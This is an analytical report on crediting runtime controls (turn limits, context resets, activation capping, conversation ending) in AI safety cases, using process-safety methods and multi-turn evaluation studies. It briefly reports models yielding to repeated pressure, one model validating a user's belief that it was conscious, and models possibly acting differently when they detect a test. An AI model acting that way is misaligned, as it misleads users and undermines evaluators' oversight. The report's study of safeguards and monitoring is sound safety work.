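# How much turn limits, context resets, activation capping and conversation ending should count in AI safety cases

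## Safety cases and what it means to credit a control

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators require one before operations can begin. More recently, AI researchers have sketched safety cases arguing, for example, that a model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack.

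An invented example shows the parts of a safety case. A company runs a chat assistant in its own phone app and handles a million conversations a day. It wants to prevent the assistant from telling someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Its claim is that this happens in no more than one conversation in 100,000. The setting is the app, adult users, text in English, and the model version now on the servers. The argument is that without a cut-off the model gives such advice in about one conversation in 10,000, nearly always late in a long exchange, and that the app ends long exchanges early enough to prevent at least nine in ten of those replies. The evidence for these steps is conversation logs from before the cut-off existed, test conversations that steer toward the bad advice, and a check that the app closes sessions when it should.

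The claim is deliberately narrow. If the company launches in Portuguese, its old tests may still be good, but they support a claim about a different setting.

The cut-off in the example is a runtime control, a measure that acts while the model is in use and leaves its trained weights unchanged. This report covers four such controls. A turn limit sets a maximum number of turns in a session or a day, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A context reset removes or replaces the earlier conversation in the model's input before its next reply. Activation capping keeps the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to each word) at or above a set floor along one direction, the Assistant Axis, which separates the default assistant character from other roles. Conversation ending closes a session to further messages, which the model can choose to do or an outside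 system such as a monitor can trigger. One reason to use any of these controls is persona drift, in which a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation.

None of the four controls changes the weights, so adding one leaves the bare model as risky as before. If another firm puts the same weights in an app with no cut-off, the rate goes back to one in 10,000. The claim therefore has to be about the model together with its controls, at their actual settings, in the product people use. A control's safety credit is the amount of risk reduction the company claims for it. In the example, the company credits the cut-off with a factor of ten, and the hard part is showing that this figure is right.

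### A worked safety case for safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a whole safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's assistant is capable enough that, without safeguards, it could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot simply argue that the model lacks the ability. It has to argue that refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans and quick patching of known attacks bring the risk down far enough. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise risk in some class above a threshold T, with risk counted as expected harm (deaths a year, for example). Underneath it sit three subclaims:

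1. The assistant can push risk above T in only one way, by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, risk through that pathway stays below T.
3. The safeguards do stay in place, and stay effective, for as long as the assistant is on offer.

Most of the work goes into showing that risk through the pathway stays below T. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need. The developer then pays a red team to defeat its safeguards and get those requests answered, in any order and with any wording. For each red team member, the developer plots hours spent against requests fulfilled.

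Account bans fit badly into that procedure. Repeated bans leave red-teamers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results noisier. Clymer and colleagues therefore test bans separately. In the main evaluation, red-teamers keep their accounts but are told whenever they would have been banned, and the developer adds a penalty to their time for each ban. The penalty is based on a "ban evaluation", in which another red team tries to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the red team isn't allowed to use. If the penalty is ten hours per ban, a red-teamer who succeeds after 20 hours of work and three bans is recorded as having taken 50 hours.

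The hours then go into a simple model of how many real attempts would still succeed. Suppose a person needs r answered requests to reach a given chance of success, and could get Q a day from an unprotected assistant. They would reach that chance after r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time lost to evasion and bans. Someone who needs 60 answers at two a day gets there on day 30, or on day 80 if the safeguards add 50 days. Risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long people are willing to keep trying. Longer delays reduce risk because more people give up before they succeed.

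This seems a sensible way to credit a ban, because a ban rarely stops a determined person for good and does cost them time. (Measured in the same way, closing a chat session that the user can replace with one tap costs a few seconds.)

In the medicine example, though, nobody is trying to break anything and a single reply can do the harm, so hours are the wrong unit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is difficult to justify where a few requests are enough for serious harm, and they left fast-moving threats to future work. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and several of the supports in their outline rest on expert assessment alone. When one reply can do the harm, the natural measure is the share of dangerous conversations that the control fails to stop. Chemical engineers have been arguing since the 1990s about how to claim that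 sort of number.

### How process engineers grant credit

Chemical process engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) traces it to companies that wanted a streamlined tool with conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The analyst picks one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and lists the protections that could still stop the accident. Because the accident happens only if every protection fails, the analyst multiplies the initiating event's frequency by each protection's probability of failure.

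A demand is an occasion when a control has to work to prevent harm. The probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which the control fails. In a letter on a nuclear waste plant, the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) describes the risk reduction factor as the inverse of that probability. A factor of 10 means that the control fails on one demand in ten, and a factor of 1 means that it fails on every demand.

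*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex with a full example. A chemical reactor can over-pressurise and burst the plastic column attached to it, and the vapour can catch fire. One cause is loss of cooling water, which has happened at the plant once in 15 years. The team rounds this up to once in ten, or 0.1 a year, then multiplies it by a factor for each protection. Rules on electrical equipment make a spark less likely (0.1). The ordinary control loop shuts off the steam when the reactor gets too hot (0.1). An alarm prompts an operator to shut off the steam by hand (0.1). Restricted access keeps people away (0.1). A relief valve vents the pressure (0.01). The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in ten million a year.

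The team then considers another cause of the same accident, a failure of the steam control loop itself. The loop gets no credit in this scenario because it is what failed, and the estimate is ten times worse for the same plant and equipment. The credit a control gets therefore depends on the scenario. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from a process-safety consultancy, gives the general rule that a safeguard may count against one hazard scenario and not against another.

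*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, allows a protection to count only if it passes all three of the guidance's tests.

A credited control must be able to prevent the consequence, which requires detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and acting in time. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is only part of a protection if nobody has arranged who will respond and how the flow will stop. Many chat safeguards have the same gap. For example, a classifier may flag a conversation for a person to read the next morning, but by then the user has read the reply. A turn limit has a different weakness because it counts turns without detecting danger. A limit of 40 turns prevents bad advice at turn 80 whenever it operates, but it deserves a risk reduction factor of 1, meaning no credit, against bad advice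 at turn 5, however reliably the counter runs.

It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other protection on the list. A shared sensor, valve or operator is enough to fail this test in the simple version of the method, and the analyst then folds the protection into whatever it shares the part with. Training slides from the consultancy Kenexis, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, turn this into rules of thumb, among them that nobody should take credit for the same operator twice. The chat equivalent is easy to construct. If the danger is that the model has drifted out of character, and the control is that same model's decision to end the conversation, then the control depends on the component that has already failed. (Common-cause failure, the failure of two or more controls for the same reason, is the broader version of the problem.)

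The protection must also be auditable. Someone has to be able to say how it could degrade, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks happen. A person in the loop needs drills and records, and a valve needs a functional test. A turn limit might need a daily test in which a scripted account tries to send one message more than the limit allows.

Even when a control passes the tests, there is a limit on how much credit it can receive. The main standard for safety equipment in process plants, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511, separates purpose-built safety systems from the basic process control system, the ordinary computers and loops that keep the plant running. IEC (2003) limited the credit for an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor below 10 unless its designers built it to the safety standard. Kenexis, in a podcast episode on the current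 text, gives the limit as 10 or less and adds that a plant earns that much only if its equipment and testing can support it. The fuel-storage guidance applies the same cap more widely, to alarms that run through the control system and to automatic protections that do not meet the standard. When an alarm function falls outside the standard, a plant may not claim a failure probability below 0.1 for the whole chain from sensor to operator to valve, however good the sensor is.

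The limit applies even to a control with a good record. In Frederickson's example, the control loop is very reliable, and the production staff have never seen a failure that would disable it. The team still enters 0.1 because that is the lowest value the method allows. For higher credit, the standard defines integrity levels, with factors of 10 to 100 at the lowest level and 10,000 to 100,000 at the highest. Each level has stricter design and testing requirements than the one below it.

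Runtime controls look much more like the ordinary control system than the purpose-built kind. Product teams write them in ordinary software, change them when the product changes, and often run them on the same servers as the model. A ceiling of 10 is therefore a reasonable default for any single control, although engineers settled on it as a convention for plant equipment and did not derive it from data about chat models. A control that stops only half of the bad conversations has a factor of 2 and should be credited with 2 in the safety case, not 10.

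Crediting one control too generously can lead to weaker protection elsewhere, as the safety board's letter shows. At a plant for treating nuclear waste at Hanford, in Washington State, one hazard required risk to be reduced by a total factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The contractor credited two lesser protections with a factor of ten each, so the purpose-built safety system had to supply only a factor of 10 to 100. One of the two was a level detector with a valve to shut off the flush water. The board's staff pointed out that this valve could itself cause the flood by sticking open, and would then be unable to stop it. They also found that neither protection appeared in the plant's formal safety documents, so operations could have continued while one was out of service. Similarly, a developer that credits a turn limit with an unearned factor of ten may settle for a weaker monitor, or release a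 model that it would otherwise have trained further.

### From a credit to a count of harms

In the medicine example, the assistant has a million conversations a day, and in one in 10,000 of them it will give the bad advice unless something stops it. That makes 100 demands a day. If the cut-off has a failure probability of 0.1, the assistant still tells 10 people a day (100 × 0.1) to stop their medicine. That is one conversation in 100,000, so the company's claim holds, but with no margin.

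Ten a day is about 3,650 a year. The same factor of ten on a hazard that occurs once a decade would leave one accident a century. Credit is a ratio, so whether the remaining risk is tolerable also depends on how often the hazard would occur without the control. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to model failures in general (expected failures equal the number of queries times the failure probability), and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures in use. It also reports its estimates under three definitions of failure, from harmful replies only to a broad one that includes gibberish, because the count depends on the definition. In the medicine example, the company would have to decide whether "some people do feel better off it" is a failure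 before it could estimate the failure rate.

Frequent demands also strain the method. IEC's standard uses the probability of failure on demand for protections that are rarely needed, and normally switches to dangerous failures per hour once demands come more than once a year. A popular chat assistant passes that threshold on its first day. If it has 100 bad conversations a day, a failure probability of 0.1 could mean that the cut-off misses about ten every day. It could also mean that the cut-off catches all of them on nine days out of ten and, after a faulty app update, none on the tenth. The long-run average is the same, but in the second case a test on a good day would find no failures, and a company with only such tests would not know that its 0.1 came from faulty updates. A safety case for a busy assistant therefore needs evidence on how well the control tells bad conversations from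 acceptable ones when it is running, and separate evidence on how much of the time it is running.

### How many trials a number needs

Suppose the company stages n dangerous conversations and the control stops every one. The control's failure probability, p, could still be well above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the customary 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

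Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, finds it in the medical literature as early as 1975 and describes regulators' reliance on it for side effects that no trial participant had. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings it to AI testing and gets 299 clean trials for a harm rate of 1%. The exact figures for a control look like this:

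| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Clean trials needed | Harms left from 100 demands a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 every ten days |

A company needs only thirty trials to support a factor of ten, provided that every trial is a demand, the trials are independent of one another, and the control never fails. A demand is a conversation in which the harm would have followed had the control been absent, so thirty conversations about recipes that end without incident are no evidence that the control works. Thirty rewordings of one script, or thirty consecutive turns of one session, are not independent and come closer to a single trial. If the control fails once in the thirty, the company would need about 46 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 0.1.

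How much a clean result shows also depends on the grader. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, advises checking any report of zero events for how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the company's automatic grader misses half of the bad replies, thirty clean trials support a bound no tighter than about 0.2.

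The company has good reason to test the control separately, because testing the whole product would take too many conversations. The overall claim is one harm in 100,000 conversations, and supporting it directly would take a clean run of about 300,000 ordinary conversations, all properly graded. Kaur calculates the lowest harm rate this approach can support with at most 100,000 independent trials, if a clean result need only halve the odds that the rate is p rather than half of p. That limit is about 1.4 in 100,000, and the medicine claim is already below it. Splitting the claim into a demand rate and a failure probability avoids this problem. A day of old logs contains about a hundred demands, enough to show roughly how often they arise, and thirty staged demands can support the factor of ten.

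The saving has two drawbacks. The overall figure is now a product of two estimates, so if the logs capture only half the demands, the true figure is twenty harms a day rather than ten, however good the thirty trials were. The thirty staged conversations also have to be representative of a hundred real ones every day, for as long as the product runs.

### Where the comparison with a plant weakens

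The relief valve in Frederickson's example was given a failure probability of 0.01. The plant had inspected it once a year for 15 years and never found a blockage. By the rule above, 15 clean inspections support a bound of only about 0.2. The rest of the credit comes from outside the plant, because 0.01 is the usual table value for relief valves, which industry has installed and tested in very large numbers. No such table exists for activation capping or the other runtime controls, so their credit has to come almost entirely from tests of the particular control on the particular model.

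Industrial reliability figures also assume failures of a certain kind. A valve corrodes, a relay sticks, and across many valves and relays this happens at a predictable rate. IEC's standard calls these random hardware failures and contrasts them with systematic ones, such as design errors, which it says cannot be statistically quantified because the events leading to them are so hard to predict. Nearly everything that goes wrong with a runtime control is systematic. If resetting the context fails to help in conversations where the user pastes the old chat back in, it will fail in that way tomorrow as well. (The 2003 text keeps its distance from the whole subject: for one class of programmable controller at its second integrity level, it rules out systems that use artificial intelligence.)

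A failure probability of 0.1 describes the valve itself when the control is a valve, but for a turn limit it describes the mix of conversations people bring, in which nine in ten are of a kind the limit stops and one in ten is of a kind it misses. If that mix changes, the probability changes too, even if the code stays the same.

Users do change the mix, because unlike pressure in a reactor, they can look for a way around a control. Someone whose session closes in the middle of something important may well open another and carry on, even without ill will. Suppose the cut-off in the medicine example fails only with people who restart and get the same bad advice. If 10% do so in the first month, the failure probability is 0.1. If people learn that restarting works and 40% do so by the sixth month, it is 0.4, and 40 people a day get the bad advice. The thirty clean trials from before launch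 are still accurate for the first month's users, but not for the sixth month's.

A safeguard's effectiveness can change abruptly when users are trying to get around it. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release because many more people probe them and discoveries spread quickly. They simulated the worst case, in which a single technique suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so their hypothetical developer can allow itself one month to respond. Risk rises this slowly because the simulated attackers need weeks or months of help. If a single reply is enough to do the damage, the developer has almost no time to respond.

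Skilled attackers are an efficient source of evidence. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe system and one time in ten against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much when the question is whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems doesn't shift the odds, however high its success rate. Red-teaming also can't show what share of ordinary users will get past a control by accident. A safety case that covers both ordinary and determined users needs a failure probability for each, and the one for determined users will usually be higher.

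Kaur argues that a measured harm rate always depends on the tester's choices as well as the model: how they elicit the harm, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. Testers mostly stage long conversations with a script or with another model playing the user. The simulated user may give up sooner than a lonely person would, or may move toward the dangerous subject faster than a real user would, so the measured rate may be too low or too high. The problem is worse if the model can tell a staged conversation from a real one, because it may then follow a single policy for tests, and thirty trials would give little more information than one.

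Replaying logged conversations from real users fixes the wording and probably makes the test harder for the model to recognise, but it brings back the restart problem. Logged users can't react to being cut off, so a replay can show whether the control ends the conversation at turn 40 but not what the user would have done next.

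## How the risk of failure changes during a conversation

The company's factor of ten in the medicine example depends on the bad advice nearly always coming late in a long conversation. A company has to know how the risk is spread over the turns before it counts a control that limits or interrupts long conversations in its safety case.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before an event such as a death or a breakdown, has a notation for this. Per-turn risk, written h(t), is the chance that the first failure comes at turn t if none has come before. (Statisticians call it the hazard.) The chance of getting through turn t without a failure is the product of the chances of getting through every turn up to it:

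S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Small risks add up quickly. If h(t) stays at 0.5%, then S(1) is 99.5%, S(20) is about 90% and S(100) is about 61%.

A single-turn test opens a fresh session, sends one message and grades the reply, so it measures only h(1), the risk of failure on the first turn. If a model scores 99.5% on such a test, its chance of getting through twenty turns without a failure, S(20), is about 90% if the risk stays level and much lower if the risk rises. A twenty-turn test with one grade for the whole conversation measures S(20) but doesn't show on which turns the failures happened. To estimate h(t), the grader has to record the turn of the first failure in each conversation.

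### Conversations that stop early

Most conversations end before anything goes wrong, and it's easy to miscount them when estimating the risk at a later turn. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 conversations. In the first ten turns, 900 of them end without a failure. The other 100 reach turn 11, where two fail, so the risk at that turn is 2 in 100, or 2%. Dividing by 1,000 instead gives 0.2%, because it counts the 900 conversations that had already ended as if they had gone through turn 11 safely.

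Statisticians call those 900 conversations censored because nobody knows when, or whether, they would have failed. The usual method counts each conversation in the denominator for every turn it reached and drops it afterwards. Multiplying the resulting values of 1 − h(t) gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of S(t), which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early.

The estimate assumes that users who left faced the same risk as users who stayed, which is probably false for chat users. Someone who wants a recipe leaves after three turns, while someone in distress may stay for two hours. The 2% is then right for the kind of user who reaches turn 11, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the recipe users stayed as long. This matters little when crediting a turn limit, because the limit only affects users who stay. A worse problem arises if users tend to leave when the replies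 start to go wrong. Some conversations then end just before they would have failed, which makes the estimate too low.

Controls that cut conversations short also limit the data on later turns. If the app closes every session at turn 40, its logs won't show what happens after that, so the company has to measure the risk in later turns before it switches the limit on, or stage long conversations with the limit removed.

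A safety case also needs the number of conversations that reach each turn, because expected failures at turn t equal that number times h(t). Suppose 2% of the medicine app's million daily conversations go past turn 40, and 90 of its 100 daily failures happen after that turn. The risk in those 20,000 conversations is 0.45%, 45 times the overall rate of 0.01%. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two of these long ones.

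### Three shapes of per-turn risk

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured the per-turn risk of failure in eight language models working as agents. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of up to 20 steps, the model could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. The models, which completed 84,540 runs in total, were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

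"Failure" here means taking an imaginary marshmallow early, so the rates don't measure how often these models harm anyone. The study is useful because it recorded the step of every failure over a large number of runs, and because the models differed so much. Models took the reward at the first step in about 6% of all runs, and at some point in about 18%. After the first step, the failure rate averaged roughly 0.7% per step, so failure was about nine times as likely at the first step as at an average later one.

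The models behind that average followed three patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low, nearly flat risk throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's risk spiked early, with its failures concentrated in the first two or three steps. Risk for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also spiked early, then rose again over the last six steps. These groupings are loose, and Bogdanov and colleagues put Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one part of their analysis and with the early spikes in another. GPT-4o-mini's curve is based on about 15 failures, which is enough to call its risk low but too few to say with much confidence that it was flat.

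An invented comparison shows why the shape matters. The three assistants below fail in nearly the same share of 20-turn conversations.

| Shape of risk | Per-turn risk | Failures at turn 1, per 1,000 conversations | Failures by turn 20 | Failures after turn 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5% at every turn | 5 | 95 | 28 |
| Early spike | 6% at turn 1, then 0.2% | 60 | 95 | 11 |
| Early spike and late rise | 2.5% at turn 1, 0.1% at turns 2–14, 1% at turns 15–20 | 25 | 94 | 56 |

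In a single-turn test, the flat assistant would look twelve times as safe as the one with the early spike, although the two are equally risky over twenty turns. Closing sessions after turn 14 would prevent about 60% of the failures by the assistant with the late rise and about 12% of those by the one with the early spike.

How the risk changes during a conversation also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's first message), not just on the model. Bogdanov and colleagues gave many of their agents a role, and agents told to act as a child had nearly nine times the odds of giving in at any step as agents told to act as an adult. When the researchers removed the roles from the prompt, the early spike in risk largely disappeared and nearly every run reached the end. The same model can therefore have an early spike in one product and almost no risk in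 another.

### Wrong answers under repeated pressure

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested conversations closer to ordinary chat. They asked nine models questions from 39 academic subjects, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and then sent up to eight follow-ups meant to talk the model out of it. In some follow-ups they only asked whether the model was sure. In others they insulted it, claimed expertise, or proposed a particular wrong answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations in which the model was still correct after eight follow-ups counted as censored. The data covered 36,951 turns from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large.

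Under repeated questioning, 88 of 140 held-out conversations failed, on average between the fifth and sixth follow-up. Giving in on an exam question is not harmful in itself, but it resembles one way that harm happens, because a user who wants to stop taking a medicine may also ask the same thing eight times.

Li and colleagues also looked for warning signs by converting each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring its distance from the previous message. Larger jumps went with a much higher risk of failure at that turn, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. They call these jumps abrupt semantic shifts, which would include a sudden change of subject. In this test, however, every follow-up attacked the same answer, so most of the jumps were probably changes of tactic, such as going from a polite query to an insult.

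Greater total change since the start of the conversation, by contrast, was associated with lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that shifts gradually. A safety case shouldn't rely on this, because the same paper also finds that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed early, at a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations typically lasted nearly to the end. The method may also produce part of the apparent protective effect. One of the paper's statistical models describes each conversation by summary figures for its drift, and if those figures run up to the point of failure, a conversation that fails at round two has had little time to accumulate change.

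More generally, a lower failure rate among long conversations doesn't show that conversations become safer as they continue or that the model adapts. Suppose half of an app's conversations have a constant per-turn risk of 10% and the other half a constant 1%. The overall risk at turn 1 is 5.5%. By turn 20, most of the high-risk conversations have failed, so most of those still running are low-risk and the overall risk has fallen to about 2.3%.

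If each conversation has a constant risk of its own, this kind of sorting can make the overall risk fall but not rise. A late rise like the one in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore better evidence than a late fall that risk changes within individual runs, because at least some of them must have become riskier as they went on.

Li and colleagues also used their model to build an alarm. At each turn, the alarm estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), and goes off when that chance passes a threshold. On the held-out conversations, it went off before the failure in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead, and in 19% of those that didn't fail. If every alarm had ended the conversation, the failure probability would have been 0.24, for a risk reduction factor of about 4. They tested the alarm only on finished conversations with the same family of follow-ups,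 so this estimate doesn't account for restarts.

### Safety tests over several turns

Microsoft said in 2023 that very long sessions could confuse Bing's chat model. Developers now publish some multi-turn results on real harms. In the August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, the model might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI can see many real conversations and had little to gain from admitting this, so the statement is good evidence that some harms become more likely late in a conversation. But OpenAI gave no rates, so the statement can't be used to estimate h(t) in a safety case.

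Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 does give rates, though not turn by turn. The two share the same weights, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user with a persona, a goal and a set of tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. The reported figure is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, which is S(t) at the last turn. The results for suicide and self-harm were:

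| Model | Single-turn, harmless replies | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | not offered there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.60% | 70% (±13) | not offered there |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

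The single-turn scores are within half a point of one another. Mythos 5 has the best single-turn score but the worst multi-turn score. The margins of error are wide, so the exact multi-turn order is uncertain, but the single-turn scores clearly don't predict it.

If Mythos 5 had the same 0.33% risk of failure at every turn as it has on a single message, a conversation would have to run for about 186 turns before S(t) fell to 54%. If the test conversations ran for ten turns, the average per-turn risk would have to be about 6%, or 18 times the single-turn figure. Rising risk over the conversation doesn't explain all of that gap, because the simulated user tries to elicit a bad reply and the multi-turn rubric requires appropriate behaviour, which is probably a stricter standard than harmlessness. For example, Anthropic counts it as a weakness that Mythos 5 suggests substitute behaviours for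 self-harm, a kind of advice that clinicians dispute. The gap still shows that a company can't calculate the risk of a whole conversation by assuming that the single-turn risk applies at every turn.

The last column shows that adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app raised Fable 5's score from 58% to 96%, a much larger difference than any between the models. Over ten turns, 96% would mean an average per-turn risk of about 0.4%. A company that measures h(t) on the model without a system prompt, then ships it with a good one, would expect far more late failures than it gets. It would then credit runtime controls such as its turn limit with preventing harms that the prompt had already prevented.

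Results also depend on the harm. On child safety, Mythos 5 scored 100% on single messages and 89% over several turns. (Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores between categories, because some rubrics are harder than others.)

A long history can also make a model safer. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 judged later requests in light of what the earlier ones added up to. When a simulated user asked for the pieces of a covert influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later pieces because of the earlier ones. In tests on violent extremism, it also took earlier turns into account when the user proposed starting afresh. If someone assembles something harmful from innocent-looking parts, a model that no longer has the earlier turns lacks the information it needs to refuse.

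Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. A company that switches to a new model therefore has to measure multi-turn risk again, whether the new model's single-turn score is better or worse.

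Training can also shift failures to later turns in a conversation. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, small open models that read images as well as text. Training the 7B model against a simulated attacker that adapted to its replies raised its average safety score from 56 to 88 on single-turn benchmarks and from 25 to 65 on conversations of up to ten turns. The remaining failures came at later turns than before. A test of fixed length can therefore overstate the improvement, because some failures may have moved past its last turn.

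### Drift away from the assistant character

Failure counts show when a model goes wrong, but not what has changed inside it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for persona drift directly in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each reply, they computed the model's position along the Assistant Axis, a number that is higher when the model is closer to its usual character.

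They had a second model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each domain had five user personas with 20 topics each. To check that the results didn't depend on one simulated user's habits, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

In coding and writing conversations, all three models drifted only slightly and stayed within the range of the assistant character. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved steadily away from it and ended much further from it. This happened with every simulated user, none of whom was attempting a jailbreak. In a separate case study, Qwen first hedged when a user suggested that it was conscious. Later, after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen told the user that they weren't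 losing touch with reality.

The average position at turn 15 describes only the conversations that lasted that long, which is the same censoring problem as in the logs. Fifteen turns is also short of the medicine app's cut-off at turn 40, and the other experiments don't reach it either. Hu and colleagues stopped at ten turns, Li and colleagues at eight follow-ups and Bogdanov and colleagues at twenty steps. The company would therefore have to extrapolate or collect its own data.

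Lu and colleagues used a separate experiment with two-turn conversations to test whether drift is linked to harmful answers. They opened 2,750 conversations by giving the model one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, measured how far this moved it from the assistant character, and then followed each opening with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the model had moved, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance from the assistant accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which other character the model has taken on. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

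Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it only sometimes did. A model's position is therefore stronger evidence that a conversation is still safe than that it has gone wrong. However, this result comes from role-play prompts, and Lu and colleagues did not measure how position correlated with harmful answers in the 15-turn conversations where models drifted gradually.

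### The history or the latest message

A model might drift late in a conversation because of the text that has built up in its context, or because people say different things at turn 15 than at turn 1. Someone who opens with a question about sleep may be describing a bereavement an hour later, and that message might have moved the model just as far if it had come first. Both explanations fit the same rise in h(t), but they justify different amounts of credit for the controls. Clearing the history should help if the history causes the drift, but if the latest message causes it, the user's next message will move the model again straight after a reset.

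Lu and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages per model to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone predicted the position well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous position poorly, with an R² of 0.10. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in its usual character. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away from that character.

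Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. The numbers support this natural reading less firmly than they seem to. A message embedding also reveals the domain, so a regression that only separated coding messages from therapy messages would explain much of the variation in position, whatever had caused the drift. The low figure for changes is also weak evidence, because neighbouring messages tend to resemble each other. Most changes from turn to turn are therefore small and noisy, and would be hard to predict under either explanation. As Lu and colleagues note, the user's message depends on the conversation so far, so it partly contains the history.

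One of their case studies suggests that both the latest message and the earlier conversation matter. A user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the model's position dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, which fits the idea that the latest message determines the position. But if only the latest message mattered, one ordinary question should have been enough to bring the model back to its normal range, and it took several. Even then, the model refused the next harmful request in only half of the reruns.

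The two-turn experiment also shows that earlier text can matter, since the same 440 questions had different results after different openings. However, those openings contained an explicit instruction to play a role, which still applied when the harmful question arrived. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a long run of ordinary turns has the same effect.

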